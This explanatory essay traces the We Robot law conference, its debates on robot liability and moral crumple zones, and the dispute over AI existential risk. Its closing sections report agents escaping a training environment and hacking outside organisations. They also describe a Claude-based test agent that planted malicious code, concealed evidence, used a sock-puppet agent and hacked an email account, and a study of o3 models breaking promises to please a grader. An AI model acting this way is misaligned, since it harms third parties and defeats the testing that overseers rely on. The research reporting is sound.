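# We Robot's influence on AI law and its relation to AI safety debates

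## What We Robot is and how it grew out of internet law

We Robot is an annual peer-reviewed conference on the law and policy of robots and artificial intelligence. It began at the University of Miami School of Law on 21 and 22 April 2012, moved among law schools in the United States and Canada for years, and was held in Berlin in April 2026. Much of the audience is law professors and robotics engineers, but philosophers, company staff, campaigners and occasionally army officers also attend.

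Much of the discussion at We Robot concerns who must pay or answer for damage done by a machine. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that a person or company caused or must answer for. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the injured person need not prove carelessness. Debates about AI safety often start instead from AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. We Robot has no official position on existential risk, so any views its participants express on it are their own.

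### Founders and motive

Accounts differ on who started the conference. University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* credits A. Michael Froomkin, a professor there. net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026), by Wendy Grossman, a journalist who has written about almost every edition, names three co-founders: Froomkin, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa. Geist (2019), in *In Memoriam*, a tribute to Kerr, adds a fourth, Markus Wagner, and Kerr's obituary, published by the funeral home Hulse, Playfair & McGarry, also says he launched the event with three colleagues. The programme of We Robot (2012) is compatible with all of these accounts. Froomkin chaired the conference, Calo moderated a panel, Kerr co-wrote two of the papers and Wagner spoke on autonomous weapons. Over lunch on the second day, Froomkin led a session on whether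 and how the conference should continue.

Froomkin's reason for starting We Robot came from internet law, where he had spent most of his career. In KALW's *Keeping Robots In Line With The Law*, he told a reporter at the 2014 conference that engineers design a system to work, and "by the time the lawyers get in the room, the standards are already baked". A technical standard can settle a legal question without anyone noticing. If a protocol keeps no record of who sent a message, its designers have decided something about anonymity before any court hears a case, and changing the protocol later means changing every machine that relies on it. Stanford CIS's *Robot Law, book review*, on an anthology that came out of the conference, says that in 2012 Calo and Froomkin thought robots stood roughly where the internet had stood in 1988. That was before the web, and early enough for lawyers to help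 shape the standards.

An obvious weakness of this hunch is that lawyers who arrive early have to guess what people will do with the technology. The sharpest early criticism of the conference's best-known theoretical paper focused on this problem.

### How a paper gets in, and who talks about it

The We Robot organisers moved to anonymous review with the 2016 edition. For the Berlin conference, they asked for an abstract of 500 to 1,000 words with no names on it, plus up to five key references. Authors also sent a separate unnamed sheet giving each contributor's job title, because fully anonymous proposals had left reviewers unable to tell whether a team had the range to deliver an ambitious paper, or even whether it was a team. Successful authors had to submit a full draft by 17 March, more than five weeks before the conference, and those who met the deadline paid no fee. For the 2027 conference,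 We Robot cut the maximum abstract length to 750 words and set a deadline of 5 October 2026.

The full draft matters because a discussant, a person assigned to comment on someone else's paper, leads the session. The discussant presents the paper's main themes and then gives an opinion of them, according to We Robot's *WeRobot 2014 Conference Videos*. Discussants often come from a different discipline than the author. In the programme of We Robot (2014), Jodi Forlizzi, who works on human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, was the discussant for a law professor's paper arguing that household robots might create more housework. A discussant with that background can quickly tell the author whether the robot in the paper resembles any real one.

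Engineers also help to choose the papers, and they teach. Robohub's *Call for papers We Robot 2014* lists the roboticists Bill Smart, Holly Yanco and Leila Takayama on that year's committee with Froomkin, Calo and Kerr. Smart regularly teaches at the workshops held around the main sessions. According to net.wars, in 2016 he arranged attendees in formation to show how hard it is to get a robot to do anything. In 2018 he and Cindy Grimm explained why sensors never capture what people think they capture. Boston University School of Law's *We Robot 2023* (2023) lists him as running "Pretend you are a Robot", this time with a live robot.

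It is unclear how evenly the conference mixes lawyers and roboticists. Calo, an organiser, wrote in 2015 that it drew nearly as many roboticists as lawyers, but this was his impression and not a count. The mix was less even among authors. Of the seven papers that had their own session in 2014, only one, on automated law enforcement, had engineers among its authors.

We Robot has stayed small. Solares and Desai (2014), in *We Robot 2014 Conference Focuses on Legal and Policy Issues Related to Robotics*, reported more than 120 attendees and an acceptance rate below 25 percent. Eleven years later, Elliott (2025), in *Windsor Law connects art and AI policy at 2025 We Robot conference*, put attendance at more than 100. With an audience this small, any influence We Robot has had on AI law would have to come through the particular people who attend and the papers they go on to publish.

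### The hosts, and the centres behind them

Miami has hosted We Robot five times, in 2012, 2014, 2016, 2019 and 2021. Stanford hosted it in 2013 and 2018, the University of Washington in 2015 and 2022, Yale in 2017, and Ottawa in 2020, when the pandemic pushed the event online. Boston University and the MIT Media Lab shared the 2023 edition, and the University of Windsor in Ontario hosted in 2025. Berlin hosted from 23 to 25 April 2026. The next edition runs at the University of Oxford from 22 to 24 April 2027, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027*.

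Sources disagree about whether We Robot took place in 2024. The University of Miami School of Law lists a "We Robot Europe" for that year, but Grossman says there was no conference because the organisers wanted to return to April after the pandemic had shifted the event to September. The numbering supports Grossman, since Boston was the 12th annual conference and Berlin the 14th, which leaves only Windsor as the 13th. But the Berlin organisers called theirs the "first full European edition" on the We Robot site and the "first in-person" conference in Berlin in the call for submissions. Those phrases suggest that a partial or online event came before. The organisers probably held a smaller European event in 2024 and left it out of the series.

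Several research centres are linked to We Robot, but the involvement of people affiliated with a centre does not mean that the centre formally hosted the conference.

Stanford's law school was the formal host of the 2013 edition. Its Center for Internet and Society advertised the event in a notice that Hauert relayed in *Stanford holding second conference on robotics and the law* (2012). The centre also posted the call for papers for the Seattle edition, *Announcing We Robot 2015 Call for Papers* (Stanford CIS, 2014). Its visible contribution was this publicity and a link to one of the founders, Calo, who was an affiliate scholar there.

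Washington's Tech Policy Lab did more, hosting the 2015 conference jointly with the law school, according to its *We Robot 2015* (2015). Calo was the lab's faculty director at the time, and the lab was still sponsoring the conference in 2023.

Yale's Information Society Project, which studies law and new information technologies, also sponsored the 2023 edition. The web page for the 2017 conference at Yale is in the project's section of the law school's website. We Robot also has personal ties to Jack Balkin, who founded and directs the project, and to Margot Kaminski, who was its executive director from 2011 to 2014, according to We Robot.

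Miami's list of past conferences includes only one centre as a host in its own right, Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, for 2020. Kerr was a founding member of the centre (University of Ottawa, *Our community mourns the passing of Dr. Ian Kerr*, 2019). According to Geist, bringing the conference to Ottawa was among Kerr's proudest achievements, but he died in August 2019, before it took place.

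The Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS), a German association, hosted the Berlin edition of We Robot and made comparing how different countries approach regulation a main focus of the programme. It is also a sponsor of the Oxford edition.

Calo held posts at two of these institutions at once, and Balkin and Kerr each helped found a centre that later backed the conference. The five centres therefore look more like one network of technology lawyers than five independent endorsers. Much of that network formed around the internet, and its members took up robots together.

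### Calo's case for a law of robots

*Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo 2015), published in the *California Law Review*, is the network's fullest statement of what it was doing. Cyberlaw is the field of law that developed around the internet from the 1990s. We Robot held a session on an earlier version of the paper, "Robotics and the New Cyberlaw", on 5 April 2014, with the cyberlaw scholar David Post as discussant. The abstract in We Robot's *Ryan Calo on "Robotics and the New Cyberlaw"* closely matches the conclusion of the published article. The main visible change is that "social meaning" became "social valence". In the published acknowledgements, Calo thanks Post, Froomkin and Kerr and mentions a workshop at Miami's law school, but does not name We Robot.

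Calo starts from the claim that a transformative technology has "essential qualities" that determine what lawyers argue about. The internet, for example, connected people cheaply across borders, so courts had to rethink which courts could hear a case. His working definition of a robot is a system that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. He draws three qualities from this definition.

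The first is embodiment. When software merely lost people's data, American courts mostly refused to make its makers pay, using a doctrine that limits claims for purely economic loss. In 1996 Congress also shielded internet platforms from liability for what their users say. Calo thinks these protections helped the digital economy grow but can't be kept for robots, because the same buggy code, written by many people, can now break someone's leg.

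Calo uses "emergence" to mean useful behaviour that nobody predicted. He prefers it to "autonomy", which suggests that the machine decides or intends something. Emergence complicates negligence claims. An injured person normally has to show that the defendant was careless and that the injury was foreseeable, and some test of foreseeability remains even under strict liability. Yet engineers prize emergent systems because they find solutions their designers did not think of. When such a system hurts someone, there may be a victim but nobody who could have foreseen the harm. Calo cites the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs reacted to one another, as an early warning.

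Social valence is the tendency to treat robots as something like living agents. Calo cites a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot. He suspects that the law, which divides the world into persons and things, will need a category in between.

In the 1990s, Judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the idea of cyberlaw as a separate field by comparing it to a "law of the horse". Many cases involve horses, he argued, but collecting them teaches nothing about law. Calo proposes a moderate test for when a technology justifies its own field. He considers a technology legally exceptional if bringing it into ordinary life requires systematic change to laws or institutions to preserve, or if necessary replace, an existing balance of values. Railways arguably met this test, since they hastened the spread of negligence as the measure of liability, and radio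 got its own federal commission. For robots, he suggests a minor crime of putting a dangerous system into use if it then causes harm, a smaller role for foreseeability in accident law, and a federal robotics commission to lend expertise to other agencies. He wants the new field to keep cyberlaw's habits, especially having lawyers and technical people work on the same problem, and he cites We Robot as one example.

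Calo's article deals with robots already on sale or close to it. It leaves out human-level AI, which matters for the later comparison with AI safety. Calo wrote that little in the literature gave him confidence that AI would approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future, and that the problems of conscious machines were "of entirely another order".

### Balkin's reply

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, praised the article but rejected its starting point. He argued that technologies don't have essential qualities that lawyers can identify in advance, because people keep changing what they use them for. Thirty years earlier, making calls away from home would have seemed essential to a mobile phone. In 1991 the internet seemed to be about anonymity and ignoring borders, but by 1999 people were worried about filtering and surveillance.

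He applied the same argument to embodiment. Physical injury stands out to lawyers because courts and Congress had already limited liability for other kinds of injury. A robot that breaks a limb therefore seems like a new legal problem at least as much because of existing law as because of the robot itself. It would seem much less new if the courts of the 1990s had let people sue freely over lost data.

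Balkin therefore declined to draw a sharp line between robots and AI software, and emphasized emergence instead. Cyberlaw's most famous slogan was "code is law", meaning that software constrains people as effectively as statutes do. Self-learning systems reverse this, and Balkin's phrase for them is "Code is lawless." Many people write and modify the software, so it may be very hard to say whose contribution caused an injury. Negligence is difficult to apply for the reason Calo gave, while liability without fault might stifle a young industry. Balkin also predicted that companies will opportunistically claim the credit and the copyright when their systems produce something valuable, but plead unpredictability when the systems do harm.

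He proposed a "substitution effect" in place of social valence. People mostly know that a robot isn't alive, but they treat it as a substitute for a person or an animal for some purposes and not for others. For example, an army may replace soldiers with robots because robots have no families to grieve for them.

Balkin's reply does not seem to have been presented at We Robot. He posted a draft online in March 2015, and the published text does not mention the conference. He was a discussant at the 2014 conference for a paper by Kerr and Carissima Mathen on robot judges, three hours before Calo's session.

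Balkin's view of the line between robots and software has held up better than Calo's, and the conference's own history is decent evidence of this. Grossman, summarizing the 2019 edition, wrote that the near-term danger lay less in robots than in the "pile of math that does some stuff" that people call AI. In 2023 a double session covered the European Union's AI Act, and one of its two papers was about general-purpose AI systems, which need no body. Calo had left some room for this, since he placed robots on a continuum and accepted that a projected figure able to order takeaway food might count as one. Foreseeability is a problem on either view. Both men thought that existing law would struggle to find someone responsible for what a learning system does, and neither had a settled answer.

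## What its papers and participants contributed to AI law and policy

Much of the writing that came out of We Robot deals with the problem Calo and Balkin left open, which is who should answer for what a learning system does. A good part of that writing is in three collections. Edward Elgar published *Robot Law*, edited by Calo, Froomkin and Kerr, in 2016. The sequel, *Robot Law: Volume II*, appeared in 2025, with Kristen Thomasen of the University of Windsor as third editor after Kerr's death. In 2026 the *Canadian Journal of Law and Technology* devoted a special issue to papers from the 2025 conference. According to *New publication highlights Windsor Law role in global AI and robotics policy work* (Meikle, 2026), this was the first peer-reviewed journal issue to come out of the series. *We Robot 2025* (Thomasen and Dunn, 2026), the introduction to the issue, calls the conference a primary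 site for exchanging knowledge on robotics law and policy. This is an organiser's assessment, since Thomasen chaired the 2025 conference.

### What changed between the two books

Neither book is a set of conference proceedings. University of Miami's *Professor A. Michael Froomkin edits second volume of Robot Law* says that the second volume drew mostly on people who had contributed to We Robot, but this does not show that their chapters began there. Sousa e Silva (2016), in the review *Robot Law*, noted that some texts in the first volume had already appeared in other forms. A chapter's inclusion in either book therefore shows that the editors valued the work, but it may have appeared elsewhere first.

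The 2016 book has fourteen chapters, many of them about what a robot is and whether existing law is adequate for robots. The opening chapter warns against the "android fallacy", the mistake of treating a robot as if it were a person in law. Two later chapters differ on liability. F. Patrick Hubbard argued that American liability law was already fair and efficient and needed no fundamental change. He expected manufacturers to pay more often as people did less of the driving, and thought the main difficulty would be gathering evidence about machines that learn and interact with one another.

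Curtis Karnow was less confident. Like Calo, he thought the requirement of foreseeability would make accident law hard to apply to robots that work out their own methods. As a partly technical remedy, he proposed that engineers build in the general knowledge most people in a culture share, and let the robots check and correct their beliefs. He also expected people to get better at predicting robots as they spent more time around them. Jason Millar and Kerr wrote about machines that outperform human experts. They thought that if such a machine's advice led to harm, the cause would be almost impossible to determine, so courts would be unlikely to find anyone liable.

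The first book ends with two chapters on war. Kerr and Katie Szilagyi wanted an international agreement on autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro went further and argued for outlawing them in advance, saying that humanitarian law already rules out weapons without meaningful human control.

The contents of *Robot Law* (Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen 2025) are quite different. None of the eleven chapter titles mentions war, and several chapters cover subjects that don't require a robot. Cynthia Khoo's chapter on platform algorithms and harm to marginalized communities runs to 92 pages, more than a quarter of the book. Khoo discusses "reasonable foreseeability", Karnow's subject, in relation to platforms and harm across whole groups. Other chapters concern AI authorship and the First Amendment. This range of subjects fits Balkin's view that lawyers should not draw a sharp line between robots and software.

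The editors also chose a different kind of chapter on social robots for the second book. In the first, Kate Darling suggested that some reasons for protecting animals might extend to robots designed to engage people emotionally. She accepted that such robots feel nothing. Her reasons were that abusing them might upset children who see it, or might be a sign of a violent personality. The second book opens with Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk's "Robot rights? Let's talk about human welfare instead". Darling's reasons are mostly about human welfare too, so the two chapters may be less opposed than the later title suggests.

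In *Robot Law*, a review of the sequel, Holohan (2025) says the first volume deals with foundational questions and the second with the pressing concerns that arise as robots become embedded in society. This is broadly right, but the second volume also continues many of the first's themes. The first had chapters on automated law enforcement and on turning New York traffic law into code, and the second has one on robot referees. "When AIs Outperform Doctors", by Froomkin, Kerr and Joelle Pineau, returns to Millar and Kerr's topic of expert machines. Both volumes include feminist analysis, in Sinziana Gutiu's 2016 chapter on sex robots and Thomasen's 2025 chapter on drones and privacy.

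### Authors, discussants and organisers

Thomasen is the clearest example of someone who rose through the conference's network. In her chapter in the first book, she wrote that robots that interrogate suspects raised hard constitutional questions about privacy and the right to silence, and she urged caution before the police used them. Nine years later she chaired the Windsor conference and co-edited the second book. She also has a paper in the special issue.

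The programme in Robohub's *Considering the future of law and robotics* (2016) lists Margot Kaminski as discussant for "Siriously? Free Speech Rights for Artificial Intelligence", by Helen Norton and Toni Massaro. Kaminski then co-wrote its successor, "Siri-ously 2.0", with Massaro and Norton, which appears in the second book. The session may well have led to the collaboration, though the three could have worked together anyway.

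There is less evidence for others. Darling contributed to the first book. Karen Levy co-wrote two chapters of the second, one with Tim Hwang on how machines present themselves and one with Meg Leta Jones on the referees. Woodrow Hartzog wrote the second book's chapter on unfair and deceptive robots, and Calo and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thank him in their own articles. This shows that all three belonged to the same circle of scholars, but not that We Robot advanced anyone's career.

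Some participants already worked in advocacy or government. Asaro, who gave one paper in 2016 and was discussant for another, belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Aaron Mannes, from a research programme at the US Department of Homeland Security, presented a paper on institutional options for governing robots. Such participants may have brought as many policy ideas to the conference as they took from it.

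### The moral crumple zone

The We Robot idea that is easiest to trace is Elish's "moral crumple zone." Elish, then at the research institute Data & Society, presented it in the first paper of the 2016 conference. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

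Madeleine Elish spoke at We Robot on 1 April 2016, with Rebecca Crootof of Yale's Information Society Project as discussant, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*. Elish's published article gives the year as 2015, but the conference programme also supports 2016.

The published version of *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) begins its case studies with the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and coolant drained out. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from another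 tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later found systemic problems at the plant, but said that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish points out that managers had known about the clogging for weeks and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

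Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the stall warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. In a typical report, the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors appeared only in the second half.

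Elish explains how blame moves to the nearest human. Designers give most of the control to automation, but the rule about who is responsible has not changed. American aviation regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this. Long periods of monitoring weaken a pilot's attention and skills, leaving the pilot badly prepared to take over in an emergency. Certification also shifts blame to the pilot, because regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. No certificate covers the handover itself, so when it goes wrong, only the pilot can officially be said to have failed.

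Not every accident creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the harm came to light slowly, so investigators had found the manufacturer at fault before the public heard about it. The technicians also could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which an operator was visibly present and seemed able to act.

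Her most recent case fits this description. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking.

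Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and the headlines about them, which show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Deciding that an operator took too much blame also requires judging how much the operator deserved, and Elish offers no way to measure this. The operators at Three Mile Island did make mistakes, as she accepts, and the Uber driver may have been looking at a phone. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame in the United States and expressly leaves aside theories of legal liability, though she suspects that these perceptions influence accident reports and discourage people from using their rights.

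The idea spread well beyond the conference. MIT Technology Review used Elish's work to compare the Uber crash with Flight 447, and Elish's article became a chapter of the second *Robot Law* book. By July 2026, the SSRN page for the preprint, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2016), showed 9,731 downloads and 74,475 abstract views. Those figures measure readership, not how many scholars or officials cited the paper.

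### Looking for We Robot in policy documents

The best evidence that We Robot influenced policy would be a government document that cites a We Robot paper. A citation to the later journal article is weaker, because the officials could have found the article without the conference. Testimony by a participant shows that lawmakers wanted to hear from that person, but not that they acted on anything from We Robot. A rule that merely resembles an idea from a paper is the weakest evidence, since people who face the same problem often arrive at the same answer.

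British law reform on self-driving cars is a natural place to look for Elish's influence. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, began a joint review in 2018. Their paper *Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed a new legal role, the "user-in-charge". This person would sit in the driving seat and have to be fit to drive, but would not legally be the driver while the car drove itself. If the car broke a traffic rule during that time, the regulator would pursue the company that had vouched for the system. Victims would claim from the insurer, which could then recover the money from the manufacturer.

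The commissions also dealt with the handover, the moment that worries Elish most. In their example, a car mistakenly turns the wrong way into a one-way street, and a human takes over but can't avoid a collision. It seemed fair to them that the automated system should remain responsible after the handover, an extension known as "blame time".

This is close to a legal remedy for the moral crumple zone, but neither this discussion nor the equivalent passage in the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites Elish or We Robot. The commissions took "blame time" from engineers at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology. For the claim that people are bad at passive monitoring, they relied on research in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. However, Elish and the 2018 paper both cite a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley on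 the misuse of automation. Their shared use of older research is enough to explain why they sound alike.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), recommended that users-in-charge be immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. It also recommended a defence for drivers who take over and then face a problem the system created. Users would keep other duties, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

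The immunity covers only vehicles that the authorities accept as self-driving, so it does not apply in the situation that most concerns Elish. A person using driver assistance is still legally the driver and must keep watching the road, even though the commissions cite evidence that people do this badly.

Other countries faced the same question at the time. In May 2018, Australian transport ministers approved recommendations to make the company behind an automated system responsible for its driving while people use it as intended. Germany's 2017 law let drivers turn their attention away from the road but required them to stay ready to take over, and it left the existing liability of drivers and vehicle keepers largely unchanged. Governments needed some rule for the handover, whether or not their officials had read Elish. The available evidence shows only that the British proposals resemble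 her work.

Calo's clearest institutional idea was a federal robotics commission, which he proposed in 2014 and again in his cyberlaw article. The United States still has no such commission. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo 2017) mentions much earlier calls for a Federal Automation Commission, which were also unsuccessful. Mannes's 2016 paper shows that someone inside government was thinking about similar institutional questions, but it does not show that Calo's proposal prompted this.

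Calo had more direct access to policymakers when he hosted the White House's first workshop on AI policy. The Obama administration held several such workshops in 2016 and published three reports. Hosting a workshop probably gives a scholar more say over the discussion than testifying does. But the footnote in which Calo mentions hosting it also lists his work on a Stanford study of AI and on workshops for the National Science Foundation and Homeland Security, along with co-founding We Robot. With so many routes into government, his access is hard to credit to any one of them. Likewise, Hartzog's 2023 testimony to the US Senate is good evidence that a contributor to the second book had lawmakers' attention, but weak evidence of the conference's influence.

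### Why presenting at We Robot does not prove influence

A paper can appear at We Robot and later succeed without the conference having made much difference, partly because authors must submit a full draft before they arrive and so have done most of their thinking by then. For example, Elish and Hwang published a working paper on blame and aircraft autopilots in May 2015, almost a year before Elish's talk at the conference. An undated Quartz article, *When your self-driving car crashes*, contains nearly the same sentences about "liability sponges" and "moral crumple zones" as her conference abstract, and it is unclear which came first.

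The organisers' selectivity makes the conference's influence even harder to judge. If they chose well, many of the papers would have succeeded without the conference, and a list of famous We Robot papers would look impressive even if the sessions had changed nothing.

Comparing drafts from before and after a session would give better evidence. In her 2016 abstract, Elish promised examples from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare, and discussed legal liability as well as public perception. In the 2019 article, she replaced warfare with self-driving cars and set legal liability aside. Crootof or someone in the audience may have suggested some of these changes, but the Uber crash had also happened by then, and three anonymous reviewers had commented on the article.

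In her acknowledgements, Elish thanks Crootof, Calo, Froomkin, Kerr and the We Robot community for feedback and encouragement. She also cites Calo's "Robots in American Law", which she lists as a We Robot 2016 presentation, when she argues that metaphors affect how courts interpret new technology. The conference therefore probably helped shape at least one widely read article, and participants were reading one another's papers.

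## The argument that existential risk distracts from present harms

Law professor Neil Richards and roboticist Bill Smart presented the android fallacy at the first We Robot in 2012. In their example, as Sousa e Silva retells it, a manufacturer could build a driverless car in two ways. It could use built-in software to steer the car, or it could put a humanoid robot in the driver's seat. The passenger gets the same ride either way, but a court that committed the fallacy might treat the maker of the second car more leniently because the robot looks like someone who could take the blame.

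In Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*, Grossman quotes Smart as saying at the conference that robots are "always going to be tools", however sophisticated they become. Smart and Richards also explained why people forget this. A robot's sensors pick up a half-degree change in temperature or a slight change in light that a person would miss. The robot then behaves differently in what looks like the same situation, so people find it capricious and start to think it has a mind.

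The paper was more guarded. A Slashdot post titled *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* quotes a passage from it in which robots "are, and for many years will remain, tools", which allows that this could change later. According to the same passage, the link between a user's commands and a robot's actions gets harder to trace as the robot becomes more autonomous.

If a robot is a tool, the people to investigate after an accident are its makers and users. Kate Darling applied this thinking to chatbots at the 2025 conference. According to net.wars' *Predatory inclusion*, she said that people think they are talking to a chatbot "when they're really talking to a company." Thomasen, the chair, described the problems under discussion as social, not technological.

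Alignment researchers start from a different problem. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some results over others, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system may learn to pursue something its developers didn't intend. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. Knowing what such a program has learned is useful regardless of who would have to pay for any damage it caused.

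A person can regard AI as a tool and still take existential risk seriously. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) calls even superintelligent AI a tool with no purposes of its own, but still treats alignment as a major unsolved problem, because developers can specify a task badly. One of its examples is a program that learned to collect points in a racing game by going in circles without ever finishing the race. The android fallacy is a warning about how courts assign blame, and it is little help in predicting what a machine will do.

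### Calo's case against worrying about an AI apocalypse

Calo made a much stronger claim in the last part of his 2017 essay on AI policy, arguing that AI posed no existential threat in anything like the foreseeable future. He mainly criticized *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people might turn on their creators. Calo said he wasn't speaking for the AI policy community as a whole.

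A program designed for chess can beat any human, but he saw nothing in the research that pointed towards modelling the full intelligence of even a lower mammal. He included machine learning and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, in this assessment. He also reported that the alarm came almost entirely from people who had never worked in AI, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, though he acknowledged the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an exception.

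Calo also wrote that, even if someone built a superintelligence, critics of Bostrom saw no reason why it would seek to dominate the world unless its makers had programmed it to. He cited a quip by Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, that computers don't have testosterone.

That left the possibility that AI might kill everyone by accident. In Bostrom's best-known example, a very powerful AI told to make paperclips destroys the Earth while mining for materials. Calo found this argument somewhat appealing, since computers do what people tell them and not what people want. But he pointed out that such a machine must be primitive enough to fix on one arbitrary goal, yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. He thought this combination about as unlikely as a malicious AI bent on conquest. He was more worried about people using AI to compromise nuclear security or destabilize markets,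 but saw only a narrow path from such attacks to human extinction.

Calo thought the best argument against dwelling on extinction was that it leaves policymakers less time for the harms AI already causes and may lead funders to neglect research on its present social effects. He and Kate Crawford had made a similar complaint in *Nature* the year before. But Calo conceded that even a remote chance of catastrophe would deserve some attention, and said that deciding how much was a difficult policy question.

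In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many signatories built AI for a living. Calo replied in an essay for Undark. He believed most of them were sincere but thought the industry would benefit from the warning in two ways.

One benefit was that talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than dealing with bias, surveillance, lost jobs and energy use. Calo expected that work on extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by philosophers and donations to sympathetic labs. The other benefit was publicity, because if AI could end the world, it must be powerful. Businesses will then fear being left without it, and governments may hold back on regulation so that China does not get ahead.

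These incentives are a good reason to check what companies say, but they don't make the warnings false. Calo argued separately that the risk was low, saying there was "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or escape every attempt to contain it.

### How his arguments have held up

Later evidence has weakened the argument about capability most. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. In 2025, Brookings doubted that general intelligence was near but acknowledged gains in science, mathematics, logic and coding. It attributed them to reinforcement learning, one of the methods that Calo thought led nowhere near general intelligence.

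AI has also become much more capable of acting in the world. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), Calo and four colleagues at the University of Washington discussed two announcements from that summer. OpenAI said that swarms of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped a training environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic, a rival developer, then reported that its own agents had broken into outside organisations.

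Calo said the timing made him "a little skeptical". He wondered whether OpenAI wanted its systems to seem as scary as Anthropic's, and whether Hugging Face wanted to look relevant before Nvidia bought it. He was as suspicious of the companies' motives as he had been in 2023, but now he also called this sort of emergent behaviour concerning.

Two of his colleagues doubted that the incidents showed as much as people feared. Franziska Roesner blamed companies for running complex systems without standard safeguards and auditing. Noah Smith said the danger depended on the agents' tools and permissions, and that the public knew too little about these. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, describes a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark over whether the OpenAI breakout was a case of rogue AI or human error. It could easily have been both, since a company can leave a gap in its safeguards and an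 agent can exploit it in a way nobody intended. Etzioni and Tegmark agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need.

The argument about motive works better against films in which a machine decides that it hates people than against a machine that treats people as obstacles. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings, described a case of the second kind in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing an agent based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. It hid the evidence from the software's maintainer, set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and hacked the maintainer's email. The agent did this without anyone having to program it to want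 power. This is only one case, though, and deceiving one person to finish a task falls far short of trying to rule the world.

Calo's doubt about the paperclip machine is harder to test, because nobody has built a system that can outwit humanity. But a machine with a narrow goal isn't necessarily primitive. It might understand exactly what people want and still pursue a different goal that its training encouraged.

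*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for a mild form of this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores the model's work. A "reward-seeking" model does whatever it believes the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell this model from a well-aligned one by watching its behavior.

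To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task and OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. Another copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between completing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise. With a late version of o3, the copy trained to expect a reward for finishing broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the copy trained to expect a reward for honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model had become much more sensitive during training to what the grader supposedly rewarded. The late version's written reasoning often made the choice explicit.

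This is decent evidence that a model can understand its developers' wishes and still follow a narrower aim, which is part of what Calo found implausible. It does not show that a takeover is likely. The researchers planted the beliefs themselves, the strength of the trend varied between tasks, and the models had not received the safety training that might have changed the result. The result is more worrying for safety testing, because a model that aims to satisfy its grader may pass a test without being safe.

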